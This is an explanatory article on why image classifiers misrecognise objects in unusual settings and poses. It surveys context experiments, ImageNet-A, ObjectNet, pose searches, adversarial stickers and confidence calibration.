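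Volunteers saw a box marking where the object would appear, saw the image for 200 milliseconds, and then typed one word for the object. They were more accurate with ordinary surroundings than with none, especially when the object was small. Every violation lowered their accuracy compared with ordinary scenes, even enlarging the object, which should have made it easier to recognise. Small floating objects were slightly harder to name than small objects with no surroundings, and small objects that both floated and were in the wrong place were much harder.

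Computer models tested on the same images showed a broadly similar pattern. The researchers' own network processes the object and its surroundings separately. Across 12 combinations of context and object size, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. The correlation was 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that the researchers adapted to the task. A high correlation means that the same conditions were hard for people and the model, but their error rates could still differ.

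*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) had earlier reported ten such experiments with real photographs, using 2,259 pictures of 55 kinds of object. When volunteers saw only the part of the photograph inside the object's bounding box, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Adding the rest of the photograph made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. Moderately blurring the surroundings did not reduce this benefit. Their layout mattered more, as cutting the scene into 16 pieces and shuffling them reduced accuracy, though shuffling four large pieces did not.

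In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues pasted the objects into other photographs. Some of these photographs were of the same kind of object, so the scene matched, while others had scenes that clashed with the object. Bomatter and colleagues later compared people's answers with those of several networks. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly.

| Who or what, and object size | Original photograph | Object's box alone | Pasted, matching scene | Pasted, clashing scene |
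|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, smallest | 56.0 | 10.1 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, smallest | 24.9 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| People, largest | 88.7 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, largest | 71.5 | 64.6 | 64.3 | 55.0 |

People were less accurate with a clashing scene than with no scene at all, even when the object was large. Pasting the object into a scene explains part of this, since people also named fewer large objects in a matching scene than with no scene. Comparing the two pasted conditions is therefore fairer. For large objects, accuracy was lower in a clashing scene than in a matching one by 11.7 points for people, 9.3 for Faster R-CNN and 21.3 for the network designed by Bomatter and colleagues. The drop for people, who saw each image only briefly, was thus between those of the two networks. The comparison is rough because the networks chose from 55 labels while people could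 type any word.

People do far better when the object is in full view and they have time to examine the picture. Gairola and colleagues asked volunteers to list everything they could identify in 200 of their generated scenes. The volunteers named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects it never appears with in COCO. The DINOv3 classifier's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Because the volunteers could still see the objects, poor image quality cannot explain the classifier's errors.

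Tsotsos, who worked on the elephant experiment, explained to Quanta Magazine why time might help. People who are unsure what they have seen look again and concentrate on the part that confused them. The detectors he tested process an image in a single pass, and their final layers mix features from everywhere in it.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers some indirect support. They flashed a meaningless pattern straight after the picture, which is thought to cut short further processing in the brain. After exposures of 50 to 100 milliseconds, the pattern reduced the benefit of the surroundings but did not affect recognition of the object alone. Later processing therefore seems to help people use context. The experiment compared ordinary surroundings with none, so it does not show whether the same processing protects people from a misleading scene.

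### Measuring the distance between object and background

Most of these experiments sort scenes into two groups, matching and clashing. A banana in a garden and a banana on a motorbike would both count as clashing, though one may be much harder to recognise than the other. Bersch and colleagues built a test called ImageNet-OOC1k to measure how accuracy changes as the background becomes less like the object's usual one.

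The researchers started from ImageNet photographs in which the object's outline was already marked. To make the backgrounds, they removed the object, filled the hole with plausible scenery and checked each result by eye. This gave 1,137 backgrounds, of which 558 show nature, 533 show rooms, roads and other human surroundings, and 46 fit neither group. The objects are 12,321 cut-outs from 918 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which allows about 14 million pairings of object and background. The researchers used 260 of the backgrounds to make 953,862 composite images. They placed each object at random, usually with its longer side about half as long as the matching side of the picture.

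Each background keeps the label of the object that was removed from it. The distance between an object and a background is then the distance between two labels, and Bersch and colleagues calculate it from the weights of trained classifiers. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each label. It computes the label's score by multiplying each weight by the matching feature of the image and adding up the results. Labels that depend on similar features therefore have similar rows. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the rows for labels i and j, their distance is

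d(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| × |uⱼ|)

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and |u| is the length of a row, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a classifier uses only two features, and its rows are (4, 3) for "motorcycle", (3, 4) for "bicycle" and (−3, 4) for "banana". All three rows have length 5. For motorcycle and bicycle, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For motorcycle and banana, they add up to −12 + 12 = 0, so the distance is 1.

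Real rows have hundreds or thousands of entries. Because different classifiers give somewhat different distances, Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they ranked the labels from nearest to farthest.

Before combining objects and backgrounds, they tested each separately. On plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, the classifiers were 12 to 16 points less accurate than on the original photographs. The choice among these backgrounds made little difference. On backgrounds alone, six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers on backgrounds alone were among the 25 labels nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. Some wrong answers, such as "seashore" for a coast, correctly described the scene.

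All 35 models became less accurate on the composites as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest labels than for the 25 nearest, depending on the model, and 14.5 points lower on average. A straight line fitted to all the composites falls by only about 0.93 points per 100 ranks, or 9 points over the whole range, so accuracy probably drops faster near one or both ends. The right label also became less likely to appear among a model's top five answers, although in some failures parts of the network still responded to the object.

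This test pastes the banana onto a road or garage background with the motorcycle removed. It therefore measures the effect of the setting, but not of a visible motorcycle that the classifier could label instead. The effect could well be larger in a photograph that shows both the banana and a motorcycle.

### Does the decline survive scrutiny?

Pasting can make an object harder to recognise, but it can explain a decline only if it does more harm at greater distances. Bersch and colleagues tested whether 18 properties of the composites, including the object's size, position and outline complexity, were correlated with distance. None had a correlation above 0.027. The property with the largest harmful effect, the area of the object's box, could account for about 0.4 points of the 14.5-point decline. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, also accounting for the contrast along the object's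 edges left the decline almost unchanged.

The choice of objects mattered more, because some cut-outs are hard to recognise anywhere and these were apparently more common at large distances. Adjusting for the average difficulty of each cut-out and background, along with position and size, shrank the decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points, but it remained in all 35 models. The analysis cannot rule out that mismatches specific to a pair, such as a sunlit banana in a dark garage, contribute to the remaining decline, because these may also become more common as the distance grows.

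Results also differed widely between backgrounds, which the averages don't show. As the distance between labels grew, accuracy tended to fall or showed no trend for 184 of the 260 backgrounds, but tended to rise for the other 76. The backgrounds with the steadiest declines were mostly nature scenes, while human surroundings were more common among those where accuracy rose. Bersch and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a forest or a sea creates stronger expectations than a table or a room, where many different things may be found. If they are right, the distance between two labels is not enough to predict how a classifier will handle a particular photograph.

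The reasoning may also be circular, since the researchers used classifiers' weights to predict classifiers' errors. Eight of the ten classifiers that supplied the distances were also among the 35 tested. But accuracy fell nearly as much in models from unrelated families (13.3 points) as in those eight (15.4 points). The researchers also calculated distances from three networks that had learned their features without labels, adding only a new last layer trained on ImageNet's labels. With these distances, accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points.

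Bersch and colleagues also tried three other measures of the distance between an object and its surroundings. With each, accuracy fell at first and then rose as the distance increased. The first measure counted the links between the two labels in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. The second used the vision-language model CLIP to compare phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a motorcycle", and the third measured how similar photographs of the two classes look. With the second and third measures, average accuracy was higher at the largest distances than at the smallest.

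The example with two features suggests why the classifiers' own weights predict errors better than WordNet's hierarchy, which has no direct connection to the scores. Suppose a motorcycle background contributes feature values of 0.4 and 0.3. This adds 2.5 to the score for "motorcycle", 2.4 to the score for "bicycle" and nothing to the score for "banana". The background therefore raises the correct label's score almost as much for a pasted bicycle as for a motorcycle, but for a pasted banana it raises only the scores of two wrong labels. In a deep network, the features of object and background do not simply add up, but the calculation shows that some decline follows from how the last layer works.

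Zlotnikov and colleagues used NPMI, a measure of how strongly two things are associated, to sort objects in unedited COCO photographs into five equal groups by how likely each object was in its type of scene. All five detectors did best on the middle group, where object and scene appear together about as often as chance predicts. Their average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was 23% to 35% lower in the group with the least likely scenes and 6% to 14% lower in the group with the most likely scenes. The researchers suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about familiar scenes and fail when an object only partly fits them. A simpler possibility is that the groups contain different objects, some of which are harder to detect. For instance, spoons are very likely to be found in kitchens, but they are small and often half hidden.

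## Hard images that are found, staged or searched for

Composite images show how errors change with the background, but many look unlike anything a camera would record. Researchers have obtained more natural-looking hard images in three ways, and an error rate means something different for each.

Some researchers collect existing photographs and keep the ones that a classifier gets wrong. Error rates on such a collection are high by design, and they mostly measure whether other classifiers make the same mistakes. Other researchers have people photograph objects in randomly assigned places and positions, without consulting a classifier. The error rate estimates how often a classifier fails on pictures taken this way. Others use a computer to search for a picture that makes a particular classifier fail. A successful search proves that such pictures exist but doesn't show how common they are.

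### Photographs that a network got wrong

ImageNet-A, the collection of natural adversarial examples mentioned above, contains 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, like taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They downloaded photographs for these labels from iNaturalist, where users identify wildlife, and Flickr, where users tag pictures of all sorts. They avoided image search engines because these rank results with neural networks and might have hidden the pictures that networks get wrong.

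Two versions of ResNet-50 then did most of the filtering, each labelling ten crops of every photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either network got even one crop right or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others, so the researchers kept at most 15 photographs of each. Finally, they looked through the remainder and picked good pictures that had the right label and showed only one of the 200 classes. A banana on a motorbike could pass this last check, because the 200 labels include "banana" but none for a motorbike. A classifier limited to those labels could not answer "motorcycle", which would be defensible, so any answer but "banana" would be a real error.

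For the label "dragonfly", the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The first filter left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The researchers then chose 80 by hand, though they could have kept hundreds more. The 80 are about one in a thousand of the originals, so they aren't evidence that networks usually fail on dragonflies. The 11% that survived the first filter isn't an error rate either. It leaves out some errors, because a photograph survived only if both networks failed on all ten crops, but it may still be too high, because some of the user-supplied photographs presumably had wrong tags or showed no clear dragonfly.

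ImageNet-A contains only photographs that the filtering networks mislabeled, so another network's score on it depends on how closely its mistakes resemble theirs. Suppose a reference network labels 9,000 of 10,000 photographs correctly, and those 9,000 are deleted. A second network that is also right on 90% of the full set would get about 900 of the remaining 1,000 right if its mistakes were independent of the first network's, but none right if it made exactly the same mistakes.

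The first results were close to the second case. AlexNet scored 1.8% and ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. DenseNet-121, another standard network of the time, scored 2.2%, roughly 90 points below its accuracy on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch also scored 2.2%, so it shared nearly all the errors of the ResNet-50 used for filtering. The researchers had checked every picture by hand, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain such low scores.

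A higher score on ImageNet-A can mean that a model recognises objects better, or only that it fails on different photographs from ResNet-50. DeiT-base, which has a different design but also trained on ImageNet alone, scored 28.2%, and either explanation could account for that. Failing on different photographs is not enough to solve the whole set, however. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a sizeable minority of the pictures are harder for networks in general because they are foggy, out of focus or partly hidden by plants. They also trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and saw no clear improvement on the other 20%, so there does not seem to be one simple trick that a network can learn to solve the set. Much newer models score far higher, such as SigLIP2 at 60.9%.

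Some recurring mistakes come from colour and texture, as when the yellow shovel apparently led a classifier to label a dragonfly "banana". In a separate demonstration, a classifier confidently labelled a picture "banana", and changing the picture's colours was enough to restore the right label.

Other mistakes happen because networks associate an object with its usual surroundings. Networks predicted "nail" for pictures of bare wood, "hummingbird" for a feeder, "garbage truck" for a dumpster, "capuchin monkey" for leafy branches, and "shovel" for snow. The same shortcuts appeared in the experiments with backgrounds, but nobody had edited these pictures.

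Networks also applied some labels too broadly. They mistook thick bars for a rocking chair, many thin lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and a shadow on the ground for a sundial. They labelled ordinary cars "limousine", partly because none of the 200 labels covers cars in general. They gave pictures of one swimming alligator labels as different as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", so small changes in a scene could produce an unrelated label.

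Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate these patterns but mostly do not count them, so ImageNet-A alone can't show what share of the errors comes from context. Context is probably not the whole cause, since ConvNeXt still got most of the photographs wrong when Janouskova and colleagues cropped them to the object. (A companion collection, ImageNet-O, contains objects that ImageNet has no label for and tests whether confidence drops.)

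### Household objects in assigned positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the *ObjectNet* test set without using a classifier to select hard pictures. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app named an object and assigned it a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). Workers saw no example photographs, because examples might have influenced their choice of object. An animation showed a box with labelled faces turning into the required position, and workers lined up the real object with that box on the phone's screen.

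The aim, according to MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world’s best vision models*, was to avoid people's tendency to photograph things head-on, in their most recognisable position and where they belong, such as plates stacked in a kitchen. Random assignment breaks the link between object and room, but only within the home, so the app could assign a banana to the bathroom but not to a motorbike.

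The workers submitted 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. Many workers had photographed a picture on a screen because they did not own the object, and others had used the wrong room. Checkers had instructions to reject only clear violations, so that they would not discard pictures just for being hard to recognise. The set covers 313 kinds of object, and 113 of them, including bananas, match an ImageNet label, which allows a direct comparison.

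Barbu and colleagues tested six well-known classifiers dating from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet. The classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 kinds of object. ResNet-152 named the object correctly in 29% of the ObjectNet photographs. MIT CSAIL describes a fall from as much as 97% to between 50% and 55%, presumably counting an answer as right if the correct label is among the top five. In a small pilot, seven people were about 95% accurate, but they had the easier task of saying what objects were in the scene.

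To measure the effect of background, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy for each kind of object, then averaged the accuracies at each rank over all kinds. The best room beat the worst by 15 points. The same procedure gave a gap of 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They conclude that the three conditions together account for much of the drop in accuracy.

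Choosing the best and worst rooms after seeing the results exaggerates such gaps, though, because some rooms will do better than others by chance. Each kind of object has only about 40 photographs per room. If the room had no effect and accuracy were 29% for every kind of object, the best of four rooms would still beat the worst by about 15 points on average. The expected gap is somewhat smaller because real accuracy varied widely between kinds of object, but much of the reported effect of background could still be chance.

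Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs. Accuracy on the 113 shared kinds rose from 29% to 39% with eight training pictures per kind, and to 50% with 64. They had expected a larger gain, based on their experience with other datasets, and concluded that the difficulty lies in the objects' positions and settings rather than in the general look of the photographs. MIT CSAIL calls the improvement slight, which understates a gain of 21 points, although the network still failed to recognise half of the objects.

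Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that the comparison with ImageNet was unfair. ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, whereas the typical ObjectNet photograph shows part of a room containing several objects. A classifier that labels the whole picture has no information about which one the worker was supposed to photograph. Nobody had recorded the other objects in each ObjectNet photograph, so nobody could count how often a "wrong" label correctly named one of them.

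Borji drew a box around the right object in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 shared kinds and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs. By this measure, showing the networks only the boxed object recovers roughly a quarter to a third of the original drop in accuracy.

When Borji ran the same code on boxes and on whole photographs, the gain was larger, 20 to 30 points. The code for the original study was not available, and Borji's scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones. One possible reason is that Borji did not combine a network's predictions for several altered copies of each photograph, a common way to raise accuracy. If using boxes would also have raised the original networks' accuracy by 30 points, it would explain up to two thirds of the drop.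 Borji (2020) calculates in *ObjectNet Dataset* that a gap of at least 15 points would still remain.

The effect was especially large for bananas. Accuracy rose from 26.9% on whole photographs to 70.3% on boxed ones, which made the banana the second easiest of the 113 kinds.

A box removes misleading surroundings, but it also removes rival objects and makes the correct object larger, as the crops by Janouskova and colleagues did. The 10 to 15 points are therefore an estimate of the combined effect of all three changes, and the effect of an unexpected setting alone is smaller.

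The rest of the drop presumably comes from rotation, viewpoint and unusual examples of each object, along with flaws in the photographs. Borji found objects half hidden by the hand holding them, a printer in dim light and a pet food container identifiable only by its printed text. A few photographs had the wrong label, and some objects were extremely hard even for people to recognize.

### Turning an object until the label changes

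With a 3D model, a researcher can leave out the surroundings and study the object's position alone. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light, shown against plain grey. The researchers first checked that Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, recognised the objects from ordinary angles. It was right 83.2% of the time over 36 upright views of each object, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet photographs, so the models' artificial look can't explain much of the later results.

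They then placed each object at random angles, positions and distances from the camera. Half of the 30 objects got the right label in fewer than about 3.1% of these poses. The paper's best-known figure, that networks misclassify 97% of an object's poses, comes from this median.

The 97% is a share of all poses in the tested range, weighted equally. A bus standing on its nose counts as much as a bus on its wheels, so the figure does not predict how often a classifier would fail on a street. Many random poses also put the object far from the camera, where it looks small, and the correct answers came mostly from nearer poses. The count includes poses that a person would find hard too, although the paper includes many misclassified images in which people recognise the object at once.

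Most wrong answers had low confidence, typically 21%, compared with 41% for right answers. But confident mistakes occurred throughout the range of poses. Together, the 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels with more than 70% confidence.

Small movements could change a label. Alcorn and colleagues took poses the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one property at a time. The smallest change that produced an error was typically about 8 degrees of forward or backward tilt, or a sideways shift of two pixels. These starting poses came from the random sample, so many of them were presumably unusual already. It may well take a larger change to cause an error from an ordinary pose, such as a bus seen squarely from the front.

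The 97% came from random sampling, but the researchers also ran searches in which a program adjusted an object's pose step by step to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label. For the typical object and label, the search succeeded in 92% of attempts. The researchers had made this easier by choosing labels that each object had already received often in the random sample. For such labels, someone who controls an object's pose can usually decide which mistake the classifier makes.

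In the paper's tests, AlexNet typically mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. This is weak evidence that the two networks share weaknesses, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.7% of random poses. How often the networks chose the same wrong label is more informative. AlexNet's label matched Inception-v3's in 10% of AlexNet's errors, and ResNet-50's matched in 28% of its errors, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 labels.

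Training AlexNet on pictures of the 30 objects in odd poses cut its error rate on new random poses of the same objects from 99.7% to 6.7%. But it still misclassified 89.2% of poses of seven other 3D models of the same kinds of object. The network had mostly learned how the particular models it trained on look from all sides, and little about how, for example, buses in general look when overturned.

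### How well people recognise odd poses

People might also misidentify an upside-down mower, so these error rates need a human comparison. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and networks the same pictures of 51 objects, with no background. They first showed 180 random rotations of each object to EfficientNet, which had done best on unusual poses in an earlier comparison. For each object, they kept one rotation that EfficientNet labelled correctly, and for 45 of the objects they also kept one that it labelled incorrectly. People and networks then chose between the right label and a wrong one that had ranked high in EfficientNet's output.

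Some volunteers saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and others for 150. A flickering pattern followed each picture to interfere with further processing in the brain. The volunteers later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50.

| Who answered | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
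|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers | 99.6 | 67.1 |

With enough time, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones. The classifiers were nearly perfect on upright objects but scored only 67.1% on rotated ones. Since guessing alone would score 50%, that is equivalent to knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest.

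The selection of pictures lowered that figure, much as it did for ImageNet-A. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the rotations that EfficientNet labelled correctly but only 54.2%, little better than guessing, on those it got wrong, so the average depends on the mix of the two. People did about equally well on both groups and were well ahead of the classifiers even on the easier one.

People did much worse when they had less time to view the pictures. At 40 milliseconds they scored about the same as the classifiers, which suggests that people need further processing to recognise an object from an odd angle. This might involve gathering more evidence, comparing parts of the object or moving the eyes. The classifiers have no equivalent, because each passes a picture through a fixed series of layers once. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a flashed pattern reduced the benefit of context,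 which also suggests that people rely on further processing.

The classifiers and the people who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds had similar scores, but they tended to fail on different pictures. The classifiers often failed on the same pictures as one another. All five chose "matchstick" for a tipped-over stretcher, perhaps because of its thin legs, while three of the four people who saw it briefly chose correctly. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely on details and people on overall structure, though they base this on a handful of examples.

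In 2024, models that answer in words varied widely on the same test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the correct answer for 97.7% of the rotated objects, nearly the same as people without a time limit, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so for 45.8%. The researchers could not tell whether Gemini used a better method or had trained on more pictures of rotated objects.

### When somebody wants the wrong label

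An attacker only needs a classifier to fail on the picture that matters. For example, one printed sticker makes an ImageNet classifier label a banana "toaster". Its designers did not try to hide it, and the sticker works when placed beside the banana, without covering any of the fruit. Like a misleading background, it changes the label by adding evidence from outside the object.

Suppose a classifier gives a banana on a table scores of 10 for "banana" and 2 for "toaster". If those are the only two labels, the probability of "banana" is 99.97%. If the sticker then adds 12 to the toaster score, "toaster" leads by 14 to 10 and its probability rises to 98%, even though the banana score has not changed. An ordinary kitchen might raise the toaster score a little, but the sticker can raise it much more because its designers optimised it to do so. The sticker does look somewhat like a toaster, so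 the classifier's answer has some basis, but a person would say that the picture shows a banana and a colourful sticker.

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed was meant to cover every kind of attacker. A model could abstain, but one confident mistake on a clear picture would break it. Attackers would receive the model's code and weights, so they could test any number of pictures privately before submitting one. Half of the prize money would go to the makers of the first model to remain unbroken for 90 days.

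This standard is much stricter than a low error rate. If a model confidently mislabels one in 1,000 of an attacker's pictures, and the mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries 3,000 pictures has a 95% chance of finding at least one such mistake. The option to abstain makes the goal conceivable, since a model can refuse any picture that looks unfamiliar.

Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, confirm that an image of a bird riding a bicycle, the closest case to the banana on a motorbike, was too ambiguous to enter in the challenge. An image of a bird in a bathroom would have been allowed if no bicycle was in view.

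The organisers began with a warm-up of fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and a third rotated and shifted the pictures. The scores count only the 80% of pictures on which a model did not abstain. A network trained on ImageNet scored 100% on ordinary pictures and 92.2% on rotated and shifted ones, but 1.6% and 4.0% on the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all of them.

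On the project page of Brown and colleagues, the organisers still say they are checking this entry and preparing the full contest, which apparently never opened. The warm-up produced a model that resisted three known attacks, but nobody claimed the main prize, and the contest never tested models on photographs that attackers chose themselves.

### Which attackers to study

The contest grew out of a dispute about what researchers should let an attacker do. Most work on adversarial examples allows only small changes. A common rule is that no value in the altered image x′ may differ from the same value in the original image x by more than a fixed amount ε:

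|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here i runs over every colour value of every pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ε is often 8, a change that is hard to see.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that this rule fits few real attackers. As Hendrycks and colleagues summarise the argument, attackers can often submit any picture they like, and can imitate pictures on which models are known to fail. Someone trying to get an advertisement for a banned product past an automatic filter has no reason to stay close to an original photograph. The advertisement only has to be clear to customers, so the seller could photograph the product from below, half wrap it or put it among toys.

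ImageNet-A supports part of this argument. Many networks that played no role in selecting its photographs also misclassified them, so an attacker could prepare pictures that fool one network and expect them to fool another, without access to the target or any calculation of pixel changes. The evidence comes from networks built between 2012 and 2020, most of them trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Such attacks should work less well on a model that makes different mistakes.

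The case for studying small changes is mainly practical. Brown and Olsson point out that researchers can assume a slightly altered picture keeps its original label. A program can then test millions of pictures without human help, whereas the contest needed a panel of people to judge every successful attack. Borji adds that artificial changes are easy to define precisely and to apply to any image, while the differences among natural photographs are hard to define at all. Two laboratories that use the same ε are testing against the same limit, but if attackers may use any photograph of a bird, the result depends on how long and how cleverly they search.

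Testing against small changes also sets a useful minimum standard. An attacker with no restrictions can still make small changes, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against unrestricted attackers. But a model that withstands small changes may still fail against other attacks, and Gilmer's side of the dispute relies on this point. Success against small changes matters to someone facing unrestricted attackers only if it carries over to other kinds of picture.

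Early evidence suggested that robustness to small pixel changes carried over poorly to other kinds of hard images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on small-perturbation adversarial examples, and it scored 1.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary version. In an earlier experiment with a related network, such training raised the ImageNet-A score slightly but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.2% to as low as 81.9%. Conversely, in the contest's warm-up, the network that coped well with rotated and shifted pictures failed on nearly all of those with small pixel changes.

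## Why the wrong label comes with high confidence

A wrong label does less harm when its confidence is low, because a person or another program can then check it. Many errors on unusual images have low confidence, as was typical when Alcorn and colleagues placed objects in random poses. But a classifier can also give a wrong label with near-certainty, such as "jack-o'-lantern" for a candle.

### What softmax leaves out

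Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between scores, so it does not measure how closely the image resembles anything in the training data. Scores of 1, −2 and −6 for "motorcycle", "banana" and "helmet" give "motorcycle" the same 95% as scores of 12, 9 and 5. The lower scores may mean the image contains little evidence for any of the three labels, but the percentages do not show this.

The exponentials also turn modest leads in score into near-certainty. With two labels, a lead of 2 gives the leader 88% and a lead of 6 gives it 99.8%. If a network adds 2 to the lead of "helmet" for each of the wheel, the handlebars and the road, as if they were independent evidence, it gives "helmet" 99.8% when the evidence justifies little more than 88%.

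A standard list of labels also has no entry for "none of these", so the probabilities add up to 100% even when the image shows no object on the list. This problem matters less for a banana on a motorbike, which does have a correct label.

Training pushes confidence up further. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that a network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its penalty by becoming more confident. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence in a correct label cuts the penalty from 0.05 to 0.001. In one run on small pictures from 100 classes, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% late in training, but the penalty on them rose because the network's probabilities had become less accurate.

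Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, using a network that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy". The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random leaf photograph gets a higher confidence than a random photograph of something else, so guessing gives 50%. Softmax confidence scored 48% for cars and 42% for flowers. Replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each label raised these figures to 75% and 79%, which suggests that competition between labels was part of the problem. Softmax also discards the overall size of the scores, but this was not the main cause here, because the energy score, which keeps that information, did no better than softmax on the original network. The study covers one small network with five labels, so the figures may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers.

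### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks apply ReLU between layers, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from the training data. Explanations of overconfidence often cite this result.

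The proof starts from the fact that every score is a linear function of the pixel values as long as no ReLU switches between zero and a positive value. These switches divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula. Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by a growing factor α moves the input along a straight line, and it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each label's score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the score with the highest rate and the others grows without limit.

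Suppose the score for "motorcycle" rises by 3 for each unit of α and the score for "banana" rises by 2, ignoring any constant terms. At α = 1, "motorcycle" leads by 1 and gets 73% confidence. At α = 10, it leads by 10 and gets 99.995%. The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided no two labels have identical weights within a region.

The theorem shows that a network need not become less confident as its inputs become stranger. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. A photograph of a banana on a motorbike is not "far away" in the theorem's sense, since its pixels have ordinary brightness and both objects may look much like those in the training data. Vision transformers, a widely used newer design, are not the kind of ReLU network the theorem covers.

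In the same paper, a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 94.9% on new pictures of those kinds. On subjects it had not been trained to recognize, its confidence was still 80.0% for house numbers and 73.8% for classrooms. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give low confidence on random noise, including noise patterns adjusted to raise its confidence. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26.3% on house numbers, but the effect did not carry over to the classroom photographs, where confidence was still 74.5%.

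### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

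ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and n is the total. The table uses invented results for 100 ordinary and 100 unusual photographs.

| Photographs | Answers in group | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Ordinary | 20 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Unusual | 50 | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
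| Unusual | 50 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point for the ordinary photographs and 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 20 = 27.5 points for the unusual ones. If only one photograph in 100 were unusual, the ECE of the mixture would be about 1.3 points. A classifier can therefore look well calibrated on a typical test set but be badly overconfident on unusual photographs, such as one of a banana on a motorbike.

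A low ECE also does not mean that confidence is useful. With 1,000 equally common labels, a program that always answered "banana" at 0.1% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that changing the number of groups used to calculate ECE could reverse whether more accurate models seemed better or worse calibrated.

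### Why a correction fitted on ordinary images can fail

The simplest correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 12, 9 and 5 become 6, 4.5 and 2.5, and the confidence in "motorcycle" falls from 95% to 80%. The labels stay in the same order, so temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong answer.

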